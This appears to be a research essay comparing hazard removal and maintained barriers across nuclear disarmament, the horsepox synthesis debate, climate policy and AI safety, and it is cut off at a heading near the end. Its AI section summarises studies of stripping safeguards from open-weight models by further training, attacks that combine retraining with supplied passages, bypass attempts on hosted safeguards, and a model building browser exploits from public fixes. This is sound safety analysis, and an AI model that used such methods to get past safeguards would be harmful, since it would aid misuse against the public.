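In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), the political scientist Nick Ritchie treats a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system of materials, competencies, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the links between these elements break. In "weak decline", a term Ritchie takes from earlier research on abandoned technologies, people no longer make or use a technology but the parts of the system remain. In "strong decline", the parts are gone or no longer fit together.

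In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to conduct an underground nuclear test within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises, and managers kept a list of retired experts they could call back. Yet a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that the country would have to reinvent the whole process. Another analyst counted 15 specialties that a full test requires.

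People who want more money for test readiness have an interest in saying this. A simple explosion would also take much less preparation than a fully instrumented test, and in 2017 the department estimated that it would take six to ten months if officials waived some of the usual procedures. Still, a rich government wanted to keep this capability, and the country still had its warheads and weapons laboratories.

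The rest of the American weapons complex also declined in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest after the Soviet Union collapsed, military officers saw less of a future in nuclear careers, and factories closed over safety and environmental problems. Critics in Congress complained of "erosion by design". The government then reversed much of the decline by spending on people and facilities.

Ritchie concludes that a weapons complex deteriorates unless people keep working to maintain it. Arsenals, like the barriers against them, therefore need money and attention every year. A disarmed country would find it hard to stay permanently ready to rearm, particularly if its public had come to see the weapons as shameful.

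The American case supports only part of this conclusion, because the United States wanted to keep its arsenal and did. No large nuclear power has disarmed, and South Africa, the closest case, had only a small programme. Ritchie also accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so, and one with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines would have a head start.

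Closing weapons institutions can also raise the danger at first, because it leaves skilled people without work. They can emigrate, taking with them skills that are hard to steal because nobody can write them down. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and its partners funded science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian projects, partly to keep their expertise from reaching other countries' weapons programmes.

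### Horsepox

Explicit knowledge alone can bring someone much closer to a hazard in biology than in nuclear weapons. A virus's genome can be written out as text, and companies make DNA to order, but no company will produce plutonium for someone who has a warhead diagram.

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta, with a colleague, published a paper describing how they had re-created horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. The DNA cost about $100,000 and the work took about six months. A WHO advisory group had concluded in 2015 that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox re-emerging. The horsepox result was strong evidence that the group was right, and it meant that guarding the two official repositories of smallpox virus could no longer be enough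 to prevent the disease from returning.

Noyce and Evans defended the work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They said that talented specialists could already learn what they needed from earlier publications, while other people lacked the advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities. They also pointed out that published methods always omit details that experts take for granted. This argument applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's first premise to virology.

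They also hoped that horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine, and that similar techniques would help researchers use viruses to treat cancer. They had the approvals they needed, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They thought governments should regulate dangerous products rather than the technology behind them. Canada already makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus, and WHO recommends that nobody outside the two repositories hold more than 20% of its genome. Companies that make DNA also screen orders for sequences from regulated pathogens.

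Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), arguing that the horsepox paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox by showing how the team had overcome particular difficulties. He quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised WHO, who said the paper contained things that he, Endy, would not have known how to do. Some virologists saw no major advance in it, but Inglesby still thinks it was unwise to publish the full process in one place.

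Inglesby also doubts the benefits. Developing a horsepox vaccine would take years and a great deal of money, which nobody had offered, and the CDC said it would have shared its own sample of the virus. He adds that the main danger was the information in the paper, rather than an accident that might infect laboratory workers or people nearby, and that this danger could extend to the whole world. He does not accept that showing something to be possible is a good enough reason to do it, since this would justify creating almost any new danger.

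Much of the dispute is about how much work a published account saves a capable outsider, which is very hard to measure. The nuclear record gives some support to each side. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb but still had to repeat most of the experiments, so instructions may transfer less than critics fear. But the British and Chinese tests encouraged other countries without revealing any instructions. The news that someone had built the horsepox virus was useful in the same way, even to people who never read the methods.

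Noyce and Evans's emphasis on skill also seems to conflict with an earlier report by WHO's smallpox advisers. After Evans described the project to them in 2016, they noted that it had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. Both can be true if work that is routine in a leading poxvirus laboratory is beyond most others. That is some reassurance for now, but less if many more laboratories reach the same level.

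Inglesby has the stronger argument about review. The scientists say they had told WHO about their research interests, while Inglesby reports that WHO's advisory committee, on which Evans sat, heard about the experiment only after it was finished. On either account, no body with international responsibility decided whether the work should go ahead, even though the possible harm was international and publication cannot be reversed.

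### Whether the knowledge gets easier to use

If nobody practises nuclear weapons design, the surviving documents will become harder to use over time. Dangerous biological knowledge, by contrast, is becoming easier to use, because synthetic biologists practise constantly, for good reasons, and their tools keep improving. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years, or halved roughly every 15 months. Long pieces of DNA cost more than this trend suggests because they need extra labour and checking, but costs are still clearly falling.

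Better equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies built the procedure into machines that anyone with a little training could use, so the ability spread without anyone leaking a secret. AI systems that advise on laboratory work could further reduce the need for skill.

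The contrast has limits, because nuclear engineers also have better computers and machine tools than they did in 1945, and a country would keep them after disarming. Iraq's experience suggests that bought equipment helps less than a buyer might hope, though that evidence is 35 years old. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is still the material, which is expensive to make and can be guarded, whereas synthetic biology has no equally scarce ingredient.

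In the invented stockpile example, destroying the stockpile cut the probability of catastrophe over 50 years from 39.3% to 27.9%, allowing for the chance that someone would rebuild it. If better tools cut the rebuilding time from five years to one, the probability rises only slightly, to 28.7%. But suppose the tools become so cheap that ten times as many groups could do the work, and the rate of decisions to rebuild rises from 2% to 20% a year. Even if rebuilding still takes five years, the probability rises to 36.2%, and most of the benefit of destroying the stockpile is lost.

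On these figures, easier techniques add to the danger mainly by increasing the number of people who could try to recreate the hazard. The hazard's faster return matters less, although the calculation again leaves out what others might do with the extra warning a slower return would give.

Persisting knowledge therefore limits what both removal and barriers can achieve, and how much it limits them depends on how easy the knowledge is to use. A removal can become more secure over time, without further spending, while the knowledge is getting harder to use. But if the knowledge is getting easier to use, even a complete removal needs barriers, such as screening DNA orders, that restrict access to the means of remaking the hazard, and those barriers must be maintained.

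### Protective knowledge

Knowledge of how to prevent harm also survives, which partly offsets the danger. If someone re-created smallpox, doctors would be better prepared than their predecessors were before vaccination, because manufacturers know how to make the vaccine and health officials know how the eradication campaign contained outbreaks.

People can practise protective knowledge openly, unlike knowledge of weapons. Universities teach it, companies sell products based on it, and health workers still give smallpox vaccines to people at risk of mpox. Its tacit part is therefore more likely to reach the next generation than the skills of a secret weapons programme.

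But protective skill can fade once people stop encountering the danger. The last natural case of smallpox was 49 years ago, so hardly any working doctors have seen a case. Noyce and Evans expect the memory of smallpox and polio to fade, and they want continued support for the agencies that would have to respond if either disease returned.

Explicit protective knowledge can also fail. The British navy largely eliminated scurvy after it began issuing lemon juice in the 1790s. In the 1860s it switched to lime juice, which contained far less vitamin C, but few people noticed the difference because steamships had shortened voyages. Polar explorers on long journeys then developed scurvy again, and by the early twentieth century many doctors blamed tainted meat. The navy had kept the rule about juice without knowing why it worked, so nobody could tell that lime juice was a much weaker remedy.

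Sometimes the same knowledge is both protective and dangerous. Noyce and Evans built horsepox hoping to develop a better vaccine. When international inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 war, a leading American weapons designer helped to judge how advanced the Iraqi designs were. A disarmed world would need inspectors who could recognise a bomb programme early, and some of them would have to understand the weapons skills that everyone else was supposed to lose.

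## Climate risk, where the three types combine

Nuclear and biological measures usually fit one type well enough. Burning a sarin shell was hazard removal, and vaccinating children was a barrier. Climate measures are harder to classify because a single measure can combine types. A law that limits emissions is a barrier, because the next government can repeal it, but the carbon dioxide it kept out of the air can stay out after the repeal. A subsidy for solar panels can end and leave behind engineers who know how to make panels more cheaply than before.

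### A hazard that accumulates

Most air pollution clears soon after people stop producing it. Soot, for example, washes out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide (CO2), the temperature would stay near its peak for centuries, because two effects roughly cancel. The oceans and plants would keep absorbing some of the CO2 in the air, which would lower the temperature, but the oceans would also keep warming in response to past emissions, which would raise it.

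Warming from CO2 therefore depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, as quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. People emitted about 42 Gt in 2025, enough to add 0.019 °C. If they halved annual emissions and held them there, the planet would still warm, but more slowly.

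The same estimate shows how much CO2 people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues allow another 0.10 °C for future changes in other pollutants. That leaves 0.16 °C before 1.5 °C, which corresponds to about 360 Gt of CO2 counted from the middle of the decade. After subtracting emissions since then and a little for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, they estimate that 130 Gt remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. At the 2025 emissions rate, that would last a little over three years.

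Suppose a country has coal that would release 20 Gt of CO2 and plans to burn it over 20 years. It could instead leave half in the ground forever, or burn all of it over 40 years.

| Choice | Warming after 20 years | Warming after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Burn everything in 20 years | 0.009 °C | 0.009 °C |
| Burn half and never burn the rest | 0.0045 °C | 0.0045 °C |
| Burn everything at half speed | 0.0045 °C | 0.009 °C |

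Measured emissions would be the same under the second and third choices for the first 20 years, but only the second makes a lasting difference. Delay still has some value, because slower warming gives people and ecosystems more time to adapt, and buyers may no longer want the remaining coal if a cheaper alternative appears.

### Fuel in the ground and laws against burning it

Leaving coal underground is closer to Haddon's first strategy, preventing the creation of the hazard, than to hazard removal in the strict sense, because it destroys nothing. The coal needs no upkeep, since it doesn't leak or decay, but the reduction in risk lasts only while nobody digs it up. People will still know how to mine and burn it, and reopening a mine may take a few years. Restarting an idle power station is quicker, and keeping an old one open is quicker still. In 2025 the US energy secretary ordered several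 coal plants to keep running, according to *Taking Stock 2025*, an annual outlook from the research firm Rhodium Group (King, Kolus and colleagues, 2025).

One country's restraint can also make fuel cheaper for others, who then burn more of it. This cancels part of the gain, by an amount that depends on the fuel and the market, so each tonne one country forgoes usually cuts global use by somewhat less than a tonne.

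An emissions law is a barrier because it needs enforcement and political support every year, but its benefit can outlast it. If the law expires after ten years, the air will contain less CO2 than it would have without the law, and this will remain true for centuries unless people later burn the fuel they saved. A limit on warheads has no such lasting effect. Once it expires, both sides can load the weapons they had held back, and the years of restraint don't reduce how many they can deploy.

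### What one repeal cost

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and the factories that make them. Congress repealed most of these credits three years later, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law passed in July 2025. The quick repeal fits the finding from state referendums that policies persist less when legislators can easily adjust them. It also makes it possible to estimate how much of such a law's effect remains after repeal.

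Wind and solar projects now have to be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits, unless construction began before 4 July 2026. Credits for buying electric cars ended in September 2025. Grid batteries still qualify if construction begins by the end of 2033. The Trump administration also set out to cancel greenhouse gas regulations, and in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency finished repealing those for vehicles.

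Jenkins, Farbes and Haley (2025), in *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition*, modelled these changes in turn. If the Biden administration's policies had continued, emissions in 2035 would have been 40–44% below their 2005 level. With the regulations cancelled and unspent funds frozen, they would be 32% below it, and with the tax credits repealed as well, 25% below. Emissions were already about 17% below the 2005 level, so the projected further fall has shrunk by about two-thirds, from 23–27 percentage points to eight.

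Using the middle of each range, annual emissions would be about 0.4 Gt higher under the new policies than under the old ones in 2030, and 1.1 Gt higher in 2035. If the gap grew steadily between these points, starting from zero in 2025, it would add up to 4.8 Gt by 2035. If all of this were CO2, it would cause about 0.002 °C of extra warming, roughly what the whole world's emissions cause in six weeks. That is small, but a later Congress could not undo it by restoring every credit. By 2035, the gap would also be adding another 0.0005 °C each year.

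Carbon Brief's *Trump's 'big beautiful bill' blows US emissions goal by 7bn tonnes* gives a larger number because it compares the new emissions path with the pledge the United States had made under the Paris Agreement, a cut of 50–52% by 2030. The old policies would have achieved only about half of that cut, so much of the seven billion tonnes would have been emitted even without the repeal.

Rhodium's separate model supports the same conclusion. In 2024 its analysts expected emissions in 2035 to be 38–56% below the 2005 level, and a year later they expected 26–35%. Some of that change comes from new assumptions about costs and economic growth. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimate that emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025 after falling for two years. However, one year's figure is weak evidence about emissions in 2035, and most of the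 repeal had not yet taken effect.

### Equipment that outlasts the subsidy

The wind and solar farms that the credits helped pay for kept running after Congress voted. A solar farm can run for 25 years or more with modest maintenance, and its owner buys no fuel, so has little reason to close it early. Installed equipment therefore protects for longer than the law that financed it.

It is still a barrier that someone has to maintain and eventually replace, and some of it depends on continued support. In *Taking Stock 2026*, Kolus, King and colleagues (2026) expect two gigawatts of American nuclear capacity to close by 2040 because a tax credit for existing reactors expires after 2032. If natural gas is cheap, they expect another five to close.

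Clean equipment also prevents emissions only to the extent that it replaces fossil fuel. New clean power plants met more than three-quarters, but not all, of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025. Worldwide, solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. The researchers project that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 Gt. But they attribute part of the fall to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and do not think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a durable decline.

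### Cheaper technology as protective knowledge

Between 2010 and 2020, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries each became roughly 90% cheaper. Subsidies in several countries created the early demand, and as manufacturers gained experience, they wasted less material, ran faster production lines and built bigger factories. Over several decades, the price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, a rate at which ten doublings reduce the price to about a tenth.

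The total number of solar panels ever made can't go down, just as the total of past emissions can't (unless people remove CO2 from the air). A government that ends a subsidy slows further learning but does not erase what manufacturers have learned. This protective knowledge is especially hard to lose because companies in many countries use it every day to make money. Much of it is in China, outside the control of US lawmakers.

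Besides knowledge, low prices require working factories, suppliers and affordable loans, all of which can disappear. Governments can also use tariffs to keep low prices from their own citizens, even when the know-how remains intact. King and colleagues report American duties of up to 3,400% on solar cells and panels from the four countries that had supplied most of them.

The repeal is a partial test of how much cheap technology can do without subsidies. The current boom is poor evidence that clean energy can manage without them, because many developers are hurrying to claim credits before they expire. In the United States, 2025 was a record year for grid batteries and the second-best year for large solar farms. Kolus and colleagues project 48–50 GW of new solar, wind and storage every year until 2030, in line with the record set in 2025.

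The 2030s will be a better test, and projections for them diverge widely. If gas is expensive and clean technology keeps getting cheaper quickly, the United States adds 53 GW of renewable capacity a year. If gas is cheap and clean technology improves slowly, it adds only 3 GW and builds 16 GW of gas plants. Emissions in 2040 are 41% below the 2005 level in the first case and 27% below it in the second. Federal and state policies are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from prices and economic growth.

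King and colleagues found that renewable power can already compete with gas in many parts of the country without subsidies. Policy still matters, however. They estimate that keeping the greenhouse gas regulations would have cut emissions in 2040 by another 0.6 to 0.8 Gt a year. Developers also face long waits to connect to the grid and restrictions on wind and solar farms in a growing number of counties, and cheap panels do not solve either problem.

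### Carbon in forests and rock

Removing CO2 from the air is climate policy's closest equivalent to destroying a warhead, but whether it counts as hazard removal depends on where the carbon goes. Streck, Minoli and colleagues define the durability of carbon removal by how long the storage lasts and how likely it is to reverse, in *Considering durability in carbon dioxide removal strategies for climate change mitigation*.

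Trees absorb CO2 as they grow and release it when they burn or rot. California lets companies offset some of their emissions by buying credits from forest projects. Each credit stands for one tonne of CO2. To insure against losses over 100 years, projects put roughly 20% of their credits into a shared reserve called a buffer pool. When a fire releases stored carbon, the state cancels credits from the pool to make up for it.

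The reserve for fire was far too small. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, a 2022 study, found that in less than a decade wildfires had used up at least 95% of the credits that projects had contributed to cover a century of fire losses. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for disease and insects. After further fires, CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that analyses climate programmes, counted nearly 11 million destroyed credits, compared with a little over six million reserved for fire, and three projects that had burned so badly they had to be cancelled. CarbonPlan (2023) calculated from the Colville project's paperwork that it had lost more than 5.5 million tons of CO2 over three reporting periods.

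Supporters of the programme reply that the pool as a whole has covered the losses. Keith (2021), in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, pointed out that it held more than 30 million tonnes and was still growing. Keith wrote for the Climate Trust, which finances such projects, but the basic argument is sound, since credits reserved for drought or insects can cover fire losses. However, credits used for fires are then unavailable for later droughts, and the pool's growth did not last. It lost more than 3.4 million credits in the final quarter of 2023 and another 0.97 million in the next quarter (Badgley 2024, *California's shrinking buffer pool*).

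A bigger reserve would help. A forest programme that expects to keep three-quarters of its carbon in the long run has to store 1.33 tonnes for every tonne it claims. If it expects to keep a tenth, it has to store ten tonnes, and if it expects to lose everything, no reserve is big enough. But the share that survives depends on future fires, which are hard to predict in a warming climate.

Storing carbon for only a century postpones warming, as burning coal at half speed does. In 2024, Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti simulated one gigatonne of emissions and one of removal over 500 years, with the carbon stored for 100 years, 1,000 years or permanently. Hausfather explains on Skeptical Science that only permanent storage fully reversed the effect of the emission. Their abstract, quoted in EcoWatch's *1000 year carbon sequestration strategies necessary to limit global heating scientists say*,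 concludes that storage for less than 1,000 years is not enough to neutralise the fossil emissions that remain in a net-zero world. Temporary storage can still slow warming while countries cut emissions.

Deep rock holds carbon much more securely. Engineers compress CO2 and pump it more than about 800 metres underground, beneath a layer of rock that gas can't easily cross. Some of it then dissolves in salty water, and some eventually turns into minerals. The IPCC judged in 2005 that well-chosen sites would probably keep more than 99% of their CO2 for 1,000 years. At first the storage is partly a maintained barrier, since operators have to seal the wells and watch for leaks. It needs less upkeep as the CO2 dissolves and turns into minerals, so it gradually becomes hazard removal. The main drawback is cost, especially when the CO2 is captured from the air.

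Even permanent storage of carbon dioxide may not restore the earlier climate. Forster and colleagues treat removing a tonne as roughly the reverse of emitting one, which is probably accurate for small amounts. But in some models, if emissions far exceed a carbon budget, people have to remove more than the excess to bring the temperature back down.

### Cooling that has to continue

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, but it would leave the CO2 in the air. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has done this on a scale that would affect the climate. It would be purely a barrier, because its effect would depend entirely on continued spraying.

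If a large solar geoengineering programme suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly. According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), 92% of the particles would remain in the stratosphere after a month and about half after eight months. The air and oceans would also take time to respond, with about half of the eventual warming arriving within a decade.

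If a programme that masked 1 °C of warming stopped, about 0.5 °C would therefore return in the next ten years. Human activity is already warming the planet by 0.27 °C a decade, so total warming over those ten years would be close to 0.8 °C, nearly three times the present rate. Ecosystems and farmers would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

A mild, unplanned version of this is already happening. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone would have caused more than 1.6 °C of warming by 2025, but that other human influences, chiefly particles of air pollution, reduced total human-caused warming to 1.37 °C. This pollution kills millions of people, so countries have good reasons to clean it up, but the decline in particles is also the main reason warming has accelerated since the 2000s.

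Parker and Irvine argue that people could probably avoid a termination shock. A shock would happen only if the cooling was large, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. If a programme masked less than about 0.4 °C of warming, stopping it overnight would add less than 0.2 °C in the following decade. Governments could end a larger programme safely by taking about 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling.

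Because the particles linger, governments would also have several months to restart the spraying after an attack or an accident, and an interruption that short might do no serious harm. If a few countries kept spare aircraft, any of them could take over. Parker and Irvine assume a cost of $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year for spraying. Even after losing 70% of its economy, the United States or China could pay for this without help, using less than 1% of what was left.

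The argument is persuasive about local disasters but much weaker about global ones. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could stop every country from spraying at once, and the survivors would then face rapid warming. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada and colleagues, 2026) adds that optimistic accounts neglect the damage, some of it irreversible, that the speed of warming could trigger. The risk of a long shutdown also grows with the length of the commitment. A 0.1% chance each year would add up to 18% over 200 years.

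Parker and Irvine acknowledge that governments might not build the backups, citing the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima accident as cases where people neglected obvious precautions. They also recognise that backups have a drawback. If many countries can keep the spraying going, a country that suffers from its side effects can't stop it, so the backups that protect against termination shock could also lock people into a harmful programme.

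### A profile for each measure

No two of these measures have the same combination of remaining hazard, upkeep, knowledge and speed of return. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | CO2 removed from the air | Upkeep | Knowledge that remains | What happens if people stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left in the ground | None | Restraint by owners and governments | How to mine and burn it | Burning resumes within months or years |
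| Emissions law | None | Enforcement and political support | Cleaner methods that companies adopted to comply | Emissions rise over several years, but past savings can last |
| Installed clean energy | None | Repairs, and replacement after a few decades | How to build it cheaply | Emissions return as equipment closes |
| Carbon in forests | Some, while the forest stands | Fire protection and replanting, indefinitely | How to manage forests | One fire season can release decades of storage |
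| Carbon in deep rock | Some, probably for millennia | Monitoring, mostly in the early decades | How to capture and inject CO2 | Little or nothing, if the site is good |
| Solar geoengineering | None | Constant spraying | How to cool the planet | About half the masked warming returns within a decade |

One measure can therefore belong to more than one type. Carbon storage in rock begins partly as a barrier and turns into removal. The American tax credits were a weak barrier that lasted three years, and their repeal reduced the expected cut in emissions by 2035 from 32% to 25%. But their benefits were only partly temporary, because they also prevented some emissions for good, paid for equipment that will run for decades and added to the world's experience in making it.

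A profile can also change which measure looks best. A government that expects to lose the next election might spend on making clean technology cheaper, which its successor can't easily reverse, even if a strict emissions limit would achieve more in the first year.

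## AI safety measures as removal and as barriers

Some climate measures need less upkeep over time, as when injected carbon dioxide turns into rock. AI safety has few such measures. A trained AI model is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and fairly ordinary software can run it. Anyone with the file can copy it and store the copy anywhere. Removing the hazard is therefore harder for AI than for a virus or a warhead, so most AI safety measures are barriers.

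### Deleting a model and publishing one

Suppose a company finds that its newest model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and deletes every copy of the weights. This is hazard removal in the strict sense, because nobody has to guard a file that no longer exists. But the company still has the training data, code, chips and staff, like a government that dismantles a warhead but keeps the pit and the factory. It could probably rebuild the model within months. Outsiders would also have to take the company's word that no copy survived, because inspectors can't observe the deletion of every copy as they can the burning of a sarin shell.

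Remaking the model also gets cheaper, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of ten a year, a model that cost $100 million to train will cost $10 million to remake a year after its deletion, and $1 million after two years. Designing nuclear weapons, by contrast, would become more expensive if everyone stopped practising it.

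Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and has the opposite effect to deleting them. Anyone can download, keep and modify the weights of an open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who release such a model permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can also remove its original safeguards by training it further.

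Keeping weights private is therefore a barrier that nobody can repair once it fails, because no developer can take a model back from everyone who has downloaded it. By contrast, the Americas lost measles elimination and regained it in 2024. In the invented stockpile example, reliable repair made a barrier nearly as good as permanent removal.

### Leaving knowledge out of a model

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from a huge collection of text, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full collection, while for the others the researchers first removed documents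 that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and documents with at least two of them went to a small language model, which classified the content as a concern or not. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

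The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects and much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. In one version of the test, they scored no better than chance. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text, which can accidentally undo other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge.

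Filtering is thus hazard removal within a single model, and the retraining experiment measured reconstitution time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could keep going, so they expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

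A filtered model can also use information it did not learn in training. In tests, the models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up information it had not learned. However, a user who can find the passage needs the model less. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, mostly prevented the models from using supplied passages in this way. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages.

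These models were much weaker than leading ones, and the test questions were multiple-choice. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, and these experiments could not test that. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. In other studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse, so filtering is unlikely to remove a tendency to deceive.

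Documents that one company filters out of its training data are still on the internet, and another developer can train on them. Filtering by one company is therefore roughly like vaccinating one country against measles, which reduces the risk there while the virus continues to circulate elsewhere.

### Repairing flawed software

AI can also help people remove hazards from ordinary software. Fixing a flaw that lets attackers into a computer removes the hazard from that computer. Persisting knowledge then does little harm, because a published account of the flaw can't be used against a computer that no longer has it. By contrast, a published smallpox genome could help someone bring the virus back.

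AI systems are quickly getting better at this kind of work. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had seen in its tests, which include finding and exploiting flaws. The same skill helps attackers, so the benefit depends on whether defenders fix a flaw before someone exploits it.

A software fix doesn't remove a vulnerability until users install it, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the vulnerability. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

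Programmers and AI systems also keep writing new code with new flaws, so the total number of flaws may not fall. But each installed fix permanently removes a flaw from a machine unless someone reinstalls the old version, and few other AI safety measures are as lasting.

### Barriers around AI models

The table applies the earlier stop-work test to AI. The answers are rough estimates.

| Barrier | Work it needs | What happens if the work stops |
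|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a hosted model | Monitoring, updates, banning abusers | Misuse gets easier within days or weeks |
| Security for private weights | Guarding systems, vetting staff | The next competent thief succeeds, and nobody can undo it |
| Export controls on AI chips | Licences, inspections, prosecutions | Buyers build up chips over months |
| Chips that need regular permission to run | Issuing permissions, fixing weaknesses | The chips stop working |
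| Company commitments | The company's own restraint | Protection ends at the next hard decision |
| Laws | Enforcement and political support | Compliance fades over months or years |

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers only send it requests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe several layers of protection for such models, including customer identity checks and filters on requests and answers. They report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. When an attack succeeds, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once.

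However, a company's hosted safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. A banned customer can switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models covers only closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

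Securing a model's weights matters most while no comparable model is public. Once one is public, someone who wants to misuse the capability has little reason to steal the weights. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They think keeping out the most capable governments would take years and drive away much of the foreign talent that American companies depend on.

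Another proposal is for governments to control advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. New software could make a chip report its location, or make it shut down unless an authority regularly renewed its permission.

A chip of that kind stops working if the authority closes, which reverses the usual effect of neglect. This also gives owners a strong motive to defeat the mechanism, and those who already have chips could decline to install the software. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the mechanism would be imperfect but expect coverage to improve as new chips replace old ones.

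### The frontier and the fixed capability

How long chip controls can work depends on what they are meant to prevent. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target, such as limiting how many companies can build the largest computing clusters, concerns the most advanced models at any given time. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, whichever model has it.

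Developers spend more on each generation of frontier AI models, but a given capability rapidly becomes cheaper to reach after it first appears. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asks readers to imagine that advances in physics kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

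Governments lost control of encryption in a similar way. In the mid-twentieth century, encryption required expensive machines, and governments largely controlled the research. Academics published strong methods in the 1970s, and by the 1990s personal computers could run them. The US government then dropped most of its restrictions. This was probably fortunate, since encryption mainly protects people, but the same loss of control over a weapon would have been a disaster.

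*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. An access effect lets more people reach a given capability, and a performance effect lets everyone achieve more with the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first and are well beyond it when others catch up. This gives defenders some warning, and often better tools than attackers have.

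### A worked example

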